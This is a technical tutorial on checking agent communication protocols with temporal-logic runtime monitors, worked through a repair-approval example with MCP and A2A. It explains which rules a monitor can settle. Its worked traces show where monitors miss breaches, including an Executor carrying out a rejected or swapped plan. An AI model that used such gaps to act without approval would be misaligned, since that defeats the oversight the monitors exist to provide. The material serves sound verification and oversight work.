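# Enforcing communication protocols between autonomous agents with temporal-logic monitors: what can be checked and what cannot

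## Agents, protocols and traces

Runtime monitoring of agent communication uses a program, the monitor, to check whether autonomous agents follow agreed rules as they exchange messages. An agent here is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions. The rules form an interaction protocol, which specifies which messages each agent may send and in what order. Many of these rules concern time, such as "no repair before an approval". Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", can express them precisely enough for a program to check.

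The subject combines two older lines of work. Multiagent systems researchers have written protocols for software agents since the 1980s, and program verification researchers developed temporal logic and the monitors that use it. Language-model agents have brought the two together in practice, because a model now chooses actions while the system runs, and some of those actions change things outside the system.

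The running example is a small maintenance team. An Operator requests a repair, a Reviewer approves or rejects it, and an Executor carries it out. Each may be a person or a program.

### Messages and protocols

A message between agents has a sender, a receiver, a type and content. When the Operator sends the Reviewer a repair request, the type is "request" and the content is a repair plan. The type marks the message as a request, a proposal, a refusal or a report. What each type means, and what it commits the sender to, is disputed.

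Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, distinguish the language of single messages from the protocol that orders them. A team can agree on the language and still have no protocol. For example, even if every message the Executor sends is well formed, the Executor may start work before the Reviewer has answered.

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) defines a protocol as specifying two or more roles, the messages that pass between them, and the conditions under which an agent in a given role may send each message. In the paper's example of a purchase, a buyer requests an item, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. After an acceptance, the seller delivers the item and the buyer pays. The conditions cover the content of messages as well as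 their order, since the payment must equal the price in the offer. On the paper's account, whether an agent was right to send a message depends only on that agent's history, meaning the messages it has sent and received so far, and not on its beliefs or on events it has not observed.

The classic protocol in the field is the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980 as a way to hand out work.

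1. A manager sends a call for proposals to a group of contractors.
2. Each contractor answers with a proposal or a refusal.
3. The manager accepts some proposals and rejects the others.
4. The contractors whose proposals the manager accepted do the work, unless the manager cancels, and then report success or failure.

Paurobally and colleagues found several flaws in a published diagram of these steps. The diagram allowed the manager to both accept and reject the same proposal, and to send acceptances to contractors who had not made one. If every contractor refused and the manager issued no new call, the conversation could not continue. If some contractors succeeded and others failed, the diagram did not specify whether the whole process had succeeded. A monitor built from that diagram would have had all the same flaws. For example, it could not have flagged an acceptance sent to a contractor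 who had never made a proposal.

### The protocols in use today

Much of the traffic of today's AI agents uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, the client, to servers that offer tools and data. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, often one from a different vendor. Both protocols specify the format of messages in detail but place few constraints on their order.

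The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is named 2026-07-28 after its release date. The project presented it as a move to a stateless design and reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's roadmap.

In the core of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), all constraints on message order come from the three patterns in its *Overview* (2026). Only the client may begin an exchange. In the simplest pattern, the client sends a request and the server answers with a result or an error. In the second, the server needs more input, such as a user's confirmation, so it replies that input is required, and the client resends the original request with the missing answers. In the third, the client subscribes to notices of changes, and the server acknowledges the subscription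 and then sends notices over an open stream.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification imposes almost no order on requests. A server processes each request independently and infers nothing from earlier ones, even on the same connection. Earlier versions required an opening handshake, but the July release removed it. If a server offers one tool for approving repairs and another for applying them, a client that applies a repair without ever calling the approval tool breaks no MCP rule.

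A developer can close this gap by having the approval tool issue an identifier and the repair tool reject any call without it. MCP requires explicit identifiers of this kind wherever state spans several requests. The repair tool can also respond that it requires input and wait for confirmation. In either case, the developer defines the rule that ties repair to approval, and a client's full compliance with MCP doesn't guarantee that the rule exists.

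A2A is at version 1.0, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* calls the protocol's first stable specification. MuleSoft's connector still targeted 1.0.0 in November, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). It is less clear how widely companies use the standard. The Linux Foundation counts more than 150 adopting organisations, while the trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

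A2A organizes work into tasks and imposes some order on the states within each task. In VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff*, a task starts as submitted, moves to working, may pause for input, and ends as completed, failed or canceled. A task that has ended stays ended, and in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a request to follow its updates returns an error. A2A does not set an order between tasks, so it has no rule that a review task must finish before a repair task begins. The calling agent also cannot see how the remote agent works, because the standard treats it as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a description of the agent, a task identifier and the task's states, but no information about the agent's tools, memory or plan.

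A repair team that runs on MCP and A2A therefore still has to write down its own protocol.

### Traces

A monitor needs a record of what the agents do. An event is one observed step, such as sending a message, receiving one or starting an action. A trace is the sequence of events in one run, and a prefix is the part of the trace seen so far. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) treat traces as words whose letters are events, so the theory of formal languages applies to them.

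The repair example needs four letters: request, approve, reject and exec, the last for the moment when the Executor starts work. To keep the count simple, each message appears once, when its sender sends it. Write Σ for this set of letters and Σ* for all finite sequences over it. A protocol is then a set P ⊆ Σ* of permitted traces, and a run conforms to the protocol if its trace belongs to P. For a team that handles one repair and then disbands, P might have just two members:

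- request, reject
- request, approve, exec

The trace "exec, request" is not in P, and neither is any continuation of it. The trace "request" is not in P either, but two of its continuations are, so it is an unfinished conversation, not a violation. A monitor must distinguish these cases, so its verdict on a prefix can be "undecided" as well as "satisfied" or "violated".

A team that handles any number of repairs has infinitely many permitted traces, so a formula or an automaton has to describe the set. Many systems also have no planned end. Bollig models their behaviour with infinite words, although the monitor only receives a finite prefix.

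Under this definition, motives do not affect conformance. Two Executors that produce the same trace conform equally well, even if one waited for approval out of caution and the other because its network connection was slow. Single letters also leave out content. For example, "exec" does not record which plan the Executor carried out. Events in real monitoring systems hold more information. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitoring framework with support for MCP and A2A, in which each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and a map of further data. Ferrando also assumes a central layer that delivers events to each monitor in a single order, which is the simplest arrangement and a useful starting point.

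### Monitoring, testing and model checking

Three methods can check a system against the same rule, and they differ in which runs they cover.

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs, usually before anyone relies on it. A tester might submit fifty repair requests, some of them dangerous, and check whether the system executes any repair without approval. One such execution proves a fault, but finding none in fifty runs doesn't prove that the next run will be correct.

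Given a mathematical description S of a system and a formula φ, a model checker decides whether φ holds on all executions of S, written S ⊨ φ. The result is only as reliable as the description. Bollig points out that a model with deliberate gaps may include executions that the real system cannot produce, so a verdict reached in advance can mislead. A description precise enough to determine what an agent will do next is rarely available if the agent is driven by a large language model.

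A proof about a protocol has a related limit, because it applies only to agents that follow the protocol. Paurobally and colleagues repaired the contract net and proved that their version terminates, in a framework that includes axioms about the agents' sincerity and trust. Their proof does not establish whether a particular contractor follows the protocol in a given run.

A monitor reads the events of a run as they occur and compares them with a protocol rule. It needs no model of the agents and works on a black box, a system whose internals nobody can inspect. However, it checks only the current run, and it may detect a violation after the damage has begun.

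One method can also support another. Bollig first uses analysis to construct monitors and show that they are correct, then applies them to the running system. A maintenance company could sensibly use all three methods by model-checking the protocol for dead ends, testing the Executor before installing it, and monitoring the team at work.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events in a trace. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977, and LTL is now a standard language for model checkers and monitors. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace. For example, the formula exec is true wherever the event is exec. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine formulas, and temporal operators let a formula refer to other positions in the trace.

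| Formula | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next event |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later event |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later event |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that |
| p W q | weak until | p holds until q does, or p holds forever |
| O p | once | p holds now or held at some earlier event |

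The first five look forward from the present position and O looks back. Bollig writes P, for "past", where others write O.

The formula p U q is true at position i if and only if q is true at some position j ≥ i and p is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j. The weak version, p W q, does not require q ever to become true, so it is equivalent to (p U q) ∨ G p.

The rule "no execution until an approval" can be written as ¬exec W approve. Replacing W with U would make the formula false on any trace without an approval, even if a Reviewer rightly rejected every request and nothing was executed. The rule can also be written in terms of what happened before each execution, as G(exec → O approve), or "always, if an execution starts, then an approval has occurred". Evaluated from the start of the trace, this formula is true on exactly the same traces as ¬exec W approve.

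The backward form can also express one of the constraints missing from the contract-net diagram. For each contractor i, the formula G(acceptᵢ → Oproposeᵢ) allows the manager to accept contractor i only if i has made a proposal.

### Seven requirements for a repair

Ferrando's paper gives an example similar to the maintenance team, an incident-response agent that may apply a fix only after an approval and a recent checkpoint of the system. Ferrando also warns that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence that it does. This holds for any such arrangement, so in the repair example the event approve occurs only when the Reviewer sends an approval. An Executor's message that "the Reviewer agreed" does not add approve to the trace.

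With "answer" as shorthand for approve ∨ reject, the team's requirements are these.

- R1. No execution starts before an approval: G(exec → O approve).
- R2. Every request eventually receives an answer: G(request → F answer).
- R3. The answer comes within five events of the request.
- R4. At no point do executions outnumber approvals.
- R5. The Executor carries out the same plan that the Reviewer approved.
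- R6. The Reviewer believes that the plan is safe.
- R7. The repair removes the fault.

R3 adds a deadline to R2 by requiring an answer within five steps of a request. In LTL, X means "at the next step", so whenever a request occurs, the formula requires X answer or XX answer, and so on up to five X's.

R4 and R5 are there because R1 is weaker than it sounds. Let A and B be two repair plans, and suppose the team produces this trace:

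request A, approve A, exec A, request B, reject B, exec B

The Executor has just carried out a plan that the Reviewer rejected, and R1 still holds, because an approval did occur earlier in the trace. R4 catches the fault: there are two executions and one approval. If the Executor instead skips plan A, the trace becomes:

request A, approve A, request B, reject B, exec B

The trace now contains one approval and one execution, and R1 to R4 all hold. R5 is violated, but a monitor can detect this only because the trace names the plans. R6 concerns a state of mind and R7 the state of a machine, and neither appears among the events. The seven requirements differ in how far a monitor can check them.

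## How a temporal formula becomes a monitor

An LTL formula is true or false of a complete trace, but a monitor has to give a verdict while the trace is still growing. Building a monitor therefore requires defining the correct verdict for every formula on every prefix.

### Three verdicts

The standard definition is the three-valued logic LTL₃, set out by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. It has the same formulas as LTL and differs only in how it evaluates them on a finite prefix. Let u be a prefix and φ a formula, and write uw for the trace that begins with u and continues with the infinite trace w. The verdict on u is:

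- satisfied, if uw ⊨ φ for every w
- violated, if uw ⊨ φ for no w
- undecided, in all other cases.

The paper's symbols for these verdicts are ⊤, ⊥ and "?". The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, because every continuation of a longer prefix that starts with u is also a continuation of u. Bollig proves that they are also final for monitors that see only part of each event.

The definition also requires the monitor to give its verdict as early as possible. It must report "violated" as soon as a breach becomes unavoidable, even if the forbidden event has not happened yet.

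Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would mislead, because it could not distinguish a rule that can no longer be broken from one that the next event may break. Researchers on agent protocols have also adopted the three verdicts. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, use them to compare LTL with their own protocol language.

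### Why the verdicts of the parts are not enough

A monitor cannot try every continuation of a prefix, because there are infinitely many. It also cannot rely on a truth table to combine the verdicts on a formula's parts, because those verdicts do not always determine the verdict on the whole formula.

A truth table for "or" cannot determine a monitor's verdict, because the same pair of verdicts on the two halves of a formula can require different verdicts on the whole. The formula F exec ∨ F ¬exec requires that at some point an execution starts or some other event occurs. Before the first event, both halves are undecided, since the team might never execute anything or might do nothing but execute. The whole formula is already satisfied, because the first event must be one or the other. In F approve ∨ F reject, both halves are also undecided at the start, but so is the whole formula, since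 the Reviewer may never answer.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) use a similar pair of formulas to explain the problem in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. According to them, the inventors of LTL₃ had concluded that its semantics could not be defined from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues show that this is true only if each part contributes just a verdict. They instead assign each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as satisfied and those that settle it as violated. A finite trace belongs to a set as soon as all its infinite continuations do.

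The "satisfied" set for two formulas joined by "or" is the union of their "satisfied" sets, plus every finite trace whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. For F exec ∨ F ¬exec, the union contains every non-empty trace, including all infinite continuations of the empty trace. The empty trace is therefore added, and the verdict is "satisfied" before anything has happened. For F approve ∨ F reject, the union lacks the traces with no answer. Some infinite continuations of the empty trace have no answer, so the empty trace is not added.

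An early version of this semantics appeared in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024). The 2026 paper proves that the semantics agrees with the original definition of LTL₃ and corresponds exactly to ordinary LTL. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked all the proofs. However, the sets are generally infinite, so a working monitor still needs a finite way to represent them.

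### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads letters. A Büchi automaton reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Bauer and colleagues turn a formula into a monitor in six steps, shown here for R1.

1. Take the formula and its negation. R1 is ¬exec W approve, and its negation holds if an execution comes before any approval.
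2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. The automaton for R1 has a state p₀ for "no approval yet" and a state p₁ for "approval seen". In p₀, request and reject change nothing, approve leads to p₁, and exec has no transition, so the automaton gets stuck. In p₁, every letter leads back to p₁. Both states are accepting. The automaton for the negation starts in n₀, where request and reject change nothing, exec leads to n₁, and approve has no transition. It stays in n₁, its only accepting state, for good.
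3. Mark each state from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace. A standard graph search does this in linear time. Here all four states qualify, including n₀, because an execution could come next.
4. Let the marked states accept finite prefixes. The automaton for R1 now accepts exactly those prefixes that can still grow into a conforming trace, and the other automaton accepts those that can still grow into a breach.
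5. Make both automata deterministic. In general, a Büchi automaton may have several transitions for the same letter. The deterministic version tracks the set of all states that the original could be in. R1 offers no such choices, so this step only adds the empty set ∅, for an automaton that has got stuck.
6. Run the two machines side by side and read off the verdict. If the machine for R1 rejects the prefix, the verdict is "violated". If the machine for the negation rejects it, the verdict is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "undecided". A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states.

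The resulting monitor for R1 has three states:

| State | Verdict | request | approve | reject | exec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p₀, n₀) | undecided | (p₀, n₀) | (p₁, ∅) | (p₀, n₀) | (∅, n₁) |
| (p₁, ∅) | satisfied | (p₁, ∅) | (p₁, ∅) | (p₁, ∅) | (p₁, ∅) |
| (∅, n₁) | violated | (∅, n₁) | (∅, n₁) | (∅, n₁) | (∅, n₁) |

Bauer and colleagues obtain a machine of the same shape for the programming rule that no thread may start before a program has finished its initialisation. Their formula uses the strong operator U where R1 has W. Using U in R1 would not change its monitor, because ¬exec U approve and ¬exec W approve differ only on infinite traces where neither exec nor approve ever occurs, and no finite prefix can show that a trace is one of these.

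### A correct monitor for a weak rule

Consider again the trace in which the Executor carries out a rejected plan:

request A, approve A, exec A, request B, reject B, exec B

The monitor for R1 is undecided after the first event and reports "satisfied" from the second event on, no matter how many executions follow. This verdict is correct because once an approval has occurred, every continuation satisfies "no execution before an approval". Bauer and colleagues point out that monitoring can stop after a final verdict, so a team that followed this advice would switch off its R1 monitor after the first approval.

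The fault is in the formula, which is too weak. A better rule would let each approval cover only one execution. Two more past operators make this easy to write. The formula p S q ("since") is true if q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every event after that. The formula Y p ("yesterday") is true if p held at the previous event. The stronger rule is then:

G(exec → Y(¬exec S approve))

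In words, whenever an execution starts, an approval has come before it and no other execution has started since that approval.

### Past-time formulas

A monitor for a rule of this kind needs no automaton construction. Whether a past-time formula is true at an event depends only on that event and earlier ones, so here the monitor can compute the value of the whole from the values of the parts. It stores one bit for each subformula and updates the bits at each event. Write [p]ₙ for the value of p at event n, and set every stored bit to 0 before the first event. The meanings of the operators give these recurrences:

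- [O p]ₙ = [p]ₙ ∨ [O p]ₙ₋₁
- [p S q]ₙ = [q]ₙ ∨ ([p]ₙ ∧ [p S q]ₙ₋₁)
- [Y p]ₙ = [p]ₙ₋₁

For example, "an approval has occurred" is true now if this event is an approval or if the bit was already 1. On the trace above, the bits develop as follows:

| Event | O approve | ¬exec S approve | R1 | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request A | 0 | 0 | holds | holds |
| approve A | 1 | 1 | holds | holds |
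| exec A | 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| request B | 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| reject B | 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| exec B | 1 | 0 | holds | broken |

At each execution, the monitor for the stronger rule checks the "since" bit from the previous event. That bit is 1 just before exec A and 0 just before exec B, so the monitor flags the second execution as a violation.

The memory a monitor needs depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the trace, so it can run for years without needing more. The stored bits show only whether the team has broken the rule so far. The monitor therefore can't report that R1 is satisfied for good, and it might not report an unavoidable breach until the breach occurs. This is often sufficient for a rule about permission to act.

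The stronger rule wrongly forbids two approvals followed by two executions, which R4 allows. Counting an arbitrary number of approvals and executions requires a more expressive language. Like R4, the stronger rule also fails to detect when one plan is swapped for another.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

R2, which requires an answer to every request, looks forward. Formula progression can handle such rules without building an automaton first. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Write p′ for the rewritten form of p. A letter becomes "true" if it matches the event and "false" if it does not, and the temporal operators follow these rules:

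- X p becomes p
- F p becomes p′ ∨ F p
- G p becomes p′ ∧ G p
- p U q becomes q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p U q)), and W works in the same way.

Suppose the first event is a request. In R1, approve becomes false and ¬exec becomes true, so the result is false ∨ (true ∧ R1), which simplifies to R1 again. If the next event is an approval, the result is true ∨ (true ∧ R1), which simplifies to "true". Three steps for both rules look like this:

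| Event read | What remains of R1 | What remains of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | ¬exec W approve | G(request → F answer) |
| request | ¬exec W approve | F answer ∧ G(request → F answer) |
| approve | true | G(request → F answer) |
| exec | true | G(request → F answer) |

A remainder of "true" means that the rule is satisfied for good, and "false" means that the trace has violated it. Other remainders can also show what the rule still requires. After the request, the remainder F answer means that the Reviewer must still answer. R3 sets a deadline of five events, and its remainder tracks how many are left. Two events after an unanswered request, it allows the answer at any of the next three.

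Progression also lets the team change its rules during a run, since there is no automaton to rebuild. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) lists this as an advantage over automata and higher overhead per event as a drawback.

### When progression reports a violation late

The accuracy of progression depends on how well the monitor simplifies the remainders. Suppose one developer adds the rule that every rejection must eventually lead to a new request, G(reject → F request). Another developer, who wants rejections to be final, adds G(reject → G ¬request). After the first rejection, the remainder contains F request ∧ G ¬request. No trace satisfies both parts, so the LTL₃ verdict is immediately "violated". A monitor that only simplifies expressions such as "false ∧ p" does not detect the contradiction and reports the violation only if another request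 arrives.

Amjad and colleagues give a small example of the same delay. The formula X a ∨ X ¬a is true of every trace, but simple rewriting reduces it to "true" only after one event. They prove that progression matches LTL₃ exactly if the monitor simplifies every remainder that all traces satisfy to "true" and every remainder that no trace satisfies to "false". Earlier work stated the equivalence without proving it or mentioning how much it depends on simplification.

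One complete test converts the remainder and its negation into Büchi automata after every event, which reintroduces the work progression was meant to avoid. Any complete test requires substantial computation. *Temporal Runtime Verification using Monadic Difference Logic* (2007) notes that, in general, reaching a verdict as early as possible requires a decision procedure for the logic, and that for most logics this is harder than model checking.

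Some other monitoring methods have the same weakness. Bauer and colleagues discuss monitors that report a violation only when the prefix alone explains it, which depends on how the formula is written. For example, G(p ∨ F false) is equivalent to G p, because F false can never hold. Such a monitor would report a breach of G p but never the same breach of the longer version.

### Size and speed

Translating a formula into a Büchi automaton can produce exponentially many states in the length of the formula, and making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential increase. For some formulas, even the smallest deterministic monitor is doubly exponential in size. A monitor can avoid storing the second increase by tracking the set of possible states as it runs, which takes some extra computation per event.

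The formulas people write in practice are much easier to convert. Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on 97 usable LTL formulas from a well-known collection of real project specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state that always output "undecided", because no finite trace can show those formulas to be true or false. For the other 54, the number of states was comparable to the length of the formula.

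Progression also has a bad worst case. One step can double the size of the formula, so the remainder may grow exponentially with the length of the trace. But with suitable simplification, only finitely many different remainders exist, so they eventually repeat and the monitor can reuse earlier results.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. They used a version of LTL in which a run may end after any event and a rule has four possible verdicts instead of three: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far, or violated so far. To avoid late verdicts, their progression monitor checks after each event whether any continuation could still change the outcome. They also tested a combined monitor that starts with progression and switches to the automaton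 once a parallel process has built it.

One set of tests came from a competition in program synthesis and had 4,471 pairs of a formula and a trace. The other had 3,637 pairs, with rules that a program had extracted from the event logs of real business processes. Each method had three minutes per pair. On the business rules, the numbers of pairs completed were:

| Method | Completed, of 3,637 | Median time when completed |
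|---|---|---|
| Automaton (faster of two tools) | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Combined | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

Over both sets, progression completed 18% more pairs than automata, and the combined monitor about 30% more. Where both basic methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Nearly all the automaton's failures happened during construction, before it had read any events. Progression spent 62% of its time checking possible continuations. In every case where progression ran out of time and the automaton did not, the correct final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest this is because a permanent verdict requires proving that no continuation can change it, which is harder than finding one that can.

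Progression did even better on rules with arithmetic, such as a requirement that a reading keeps rising. It completed 32 of 36 problems, while automata completed 19. The 36 problems are a small sample from the literature, and no method can handle every rule of this kind.

These results favour progression partly because the formulas were so large. They averaged about 5,000 symbols in the competition set and 2,000 in the business set. Progression had a clear advantage above about 1,000 symbols, but R1 has only four. The tests also included monitor construction in the measurements for individual traces, whereas a maintenance team would build its monitor once and use it for every repair. For short, stable rules like R1, an automaton is the better choice.

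When many rules are combined into one formula, progression can report a separate verdict for each, as Winkler and colleagues note, so the team learns which rule it has broken. A single large automaton cannot easily do this. The team could instead build a small automaton for each rule, but these might not detect when the rules can no longer all be satisfied together. For example, after a rejection, the separate monitors for the two contradictory rules about rejections would each still be undecided, although the team could no longer satisfy both rules.

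## What a finite trace can settle

For some rules, no monitor can reach a final verdict. One example is R2, the rule that every request eventually receives an answer, because no finite part of a conversation is enough to settle it.

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A prefix is bad for a rule if every infinite continuation violates the rule, so that the verdict is "violated", and good if every one satisfies it. Three classes of rules follow from this:

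- A safety property is a rule for which every violating infinite trace has a bad prefix.
- A co-safety property is a rule for which every satisfying infinite trace has a good prefix.
- A liveness property is a rule with no bad prefixes, so every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not imply that a breach would be dangerous.

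R1, "no execution before an approval", is a safety property. A trace violates it only if an execution comes before any approval, and the prefix ending with that execution is bad. R1 is not a co-safety property, because a trace with no approvals or executions satisfies it, but after any prefix of that trace, an execution could still come next and violate R1.

Writing R1 with the strong operator U reverses the classification. The formula ¬exec U approve is a co-safety property, because every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix ending at the first approval. It is not a safety property, because an endless series of requests violates it but has no bad prefix. Both versions of R1 nevertheless have the same monitor.

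R3 requires an answer within five events of each request. It is a safety property because a trace violates it only if five events follow some request and none of them answers that request, and the fifth event completes a bad prefix.

R2 is a liveness property, and a short proof shows that it never gets a verdict. Let u be any finite prefix.

1. If approvals follow u forever, every request has a later answer, so the trace satisfies R2.
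2. If requests follow u forever, the new requests never receive an answer, so the trace violates R2.
3. Hence u is neither good nor bad, and the verdict on u is "undecided".

Amjad and colleagues apply this argument to any rule of the form "every request is eventually acknowledged" and conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for such a rule.

A monitor can reach a verdict on some liveness properties. F approve is a liveness property, since an approval may always still come, but its monitor reports "satisfied" at the first approval. R2 has neither bad nor good prefixes, so its monitor never reaches a verdict. Amjad and colleagues call a rule without good prefixes a morbidity property, so the rules that never get a verdict are exactly those that are both liveness and morbidity properties.

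### Splitting a rule into two parts

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property, meaning any set P of infinite traces, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the set of infinite traces that have no prefix that is bad for P. C is a safety property because any trace outside C has a prefix that no trace in C shares. The liveness property L contains every trace in P and every trace outside C. Since C contains P, the traces in both C and L are exactly those in P.

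L is a liveness property because every finite prefix u has a continuation in L. If u is not bad for P, some continuation of u belongs to P and therefore to L. If u is bad for P, all its continuations lie outside C and therefore belong to L.

For example, ¬exec U approve splits into ¬exec W approve, a safety property, and F approve, a liveness property requiring that an approval eventually comes. A monitor can report violations only of the safety property, because no finite trace can rule out a later approval.

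For R2, the set C contains every trace, so a monitor can never detect a violation, and any safety property that permits everything R2 permits must permit every trace. A team that wants to detect missing answers with a safety property therefore has to forbid some conversations that R2 allows.

### Competing definitions of monitorability

Pnueli and Zaks introduced the formal definition of monitorability in 2006, but only relative to a prefix. A rule is monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation of u leads to a final verdict. To extend the definition to a whole rule, we must specify which prefixes need this property. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues found two answers in the literature (*An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, 2019).

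On the weak reading, a rule is monitorable if a final verdict remains possible after at least one prefix. Aceto and colleagues think this is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended. The strict reading, which is more common, requires that a final verdict remain possible after every prefix. Bauer and colleagues use the strict reading. They call a prefix "ugly" if none of its continuations is good or bad, so a rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

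The two readings give different results for R1 ∧ R2, which combines two of the team's requirements. The rule is weakly monitorable because an execution as the first event violates it permanently. But after "request, approve", R1 is permanently satisfied and only R2 remains. That prefix is ugly, so the rule is not monitorable on the strict reading.

Strengthening R1 so that each approval covers only one execution makes its conjunction with R2 monitorable, even on the strict reading. Two executions in a row violate the stronger rule at any point in a run, so a final verdict always remains possible. The monitor still can't detect a missing answer, however, so a compound rule can be monitorable even though one of its parts is never checked.

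Some older definitions count only safety properties, or a subset of them, as monitorable. Suppose the maintenance team holds a drill with the rule that no execution may start and the Reviewer must eventually answer, G¬exec ∧ F answer. An execution at any time would prove a violation, so the rule is monitorable on both readings above. It is not a safety property, because a drill in which nobody ever answers or executes anything violates it but has no bad prefix. Aceto and colleagues use a formula of this shape to show how much the definitions differ.

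They propose to classify rules by what a monitor can guarantee:

- Sound: the monitor never gives a wrong final verdict. Every rule has a sound monitor, since one that always reports "undecided" is never wrong.
- Informative: the monitor also reaches a final verdict on at least one trace. This matches the weak reading.
- Persistently informative: a final verdict always remains possible. This matches the strict reading.
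- Partially complete: the monitor reports every violation or every satisfaction. The rules with such monitors are the safety and co-safety properties.
- Complete: the monitor reports every violation and every satisfaction.

In this scheme a run may stop after any event, whereas Bauer and colleagues assume that it continues forever. Under their assumption, two events always settle the formula X answer, which requires the second event to be an answer. In this scheme, a run that stops after one event violates the formula, but the monitor cannot report this because a second event might still come. Aceto and colleagues prove that in their setting only the rule that permits everything and the rule that permits nothing have complete monitors.

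### The hierarchy and its cost

For infinite traces, Amjad and colleagues (2026) used Isabelle/HOL to check a hierarchy of these classes. The table illustrates the hierarchy with rules for the repair team.

| Class | Condition | Example that fits no stricter class |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Every trace has a good or bad prefix | X answer |
| Safety | Every violating trace has a bad prefix | R1, R3 |
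| Co-safety | Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | F answer |
| Obligation | The rule combines safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or" | G¬exec ∧ F answer |
| Monitorable (strict reading) | A final verdict is possible after every prefix | One execution per approval, and R2 |
| Weakly monitorable | A final verdict is possible after some prefix | R1 ∧ R2 |
| Not monitorable | No prefix is good or bad | R2 |

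Each class contains those above it, down to the weakly monitorable rules, except that neither safety nor co-safety contains the other. The strongly monitorable rules are exactly those that belong to both safety and co-safety. The last row holds the rules that belong to none of these classes.

On the strict reading, combining monitorable rules with "and", "or" or "not" always gives another monitorable rule. On the weak reading, joining two monitorable rules with "and" can give one that isn't monitorable. For example, R2 ∨ X approve and R2 ∨ X ¬approve are both weakly monitorable, because the second event can show that either one is satisfied. Their conjunction is equivalent to R2, for which no verdict is possible. A team with rules of this kind gets more information from separate monitors than from a single monitor for the conjunction.

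A program can decide whether an LTL formula is monitorable. One method builds the three-verdict monitor and checks whether each reachable undecided state has a path to a final verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives the worst-case time for this search as O(N² + NE), for a monitor with N states and E transitions. The search is fast, but N can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

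Other methods need less memory in the worst case. According to Bollig, the problem is PSPACE-complete for rules given as Büchi automata, which means that polynomial memory is enough to solve it and that it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. For LTL formulas with only future operators, the problem is at least that hard, and the best known upper bound is exponential memory. These limits hardly matter for the team's rules, since the monitor for R1 has only three states.

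Whether a rule is monitorable can also depend on what the team knows about its members. Bollig defines monitorability relative to a model of the system and considers only the prefixes that the system can produce. Suppose the Reviewer is a program that either answers at the next event or has crashed and will never answer again. The prefix "request, exec" then shows that R2 is violated, and R2 becomes monitorable. This holds only if the model of the Reviewer is correct.

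### Monitors that give up

Many monitoring tools reject rules that are not monitorable under the strict definition. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that this discards useful rules, and propose partial monitors. A partial monitor has a fourth verdict, "give up", for prefixes after which no final verdict is possible. Their program builds one from an ordinary monitor by relabelling every undecided state that has no path to "satisfied" or "violated".

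For R1 ∧ R2, the partial monitor starts as undecided. It reports "violated" if an execution comes first and "give up" if an approval comes first. "Give up" tells the team that the monitor can no longer reach a verdict and can be switched off. An ordinary monitor would keep reporting "undecided", and the team might wrongly assume that it was still checking for missing answers.

Ferrando and Cardoso use the example of a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. One rule lets low radiation readings continue until a high or medium reading appears. After a high reading, the rover must eventually receive a command to move to the decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must keep inspecting tanks forever. The monitor can confirm that the command arrived after a high reading, but it stops without a verdict after a medium one. Another rule requires that the rover always eventually inspect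 tank 1 again, and for this rule the monitor stops before the first event. Ferrando and Cardoso concede that rewriting such a rule is the better solution.

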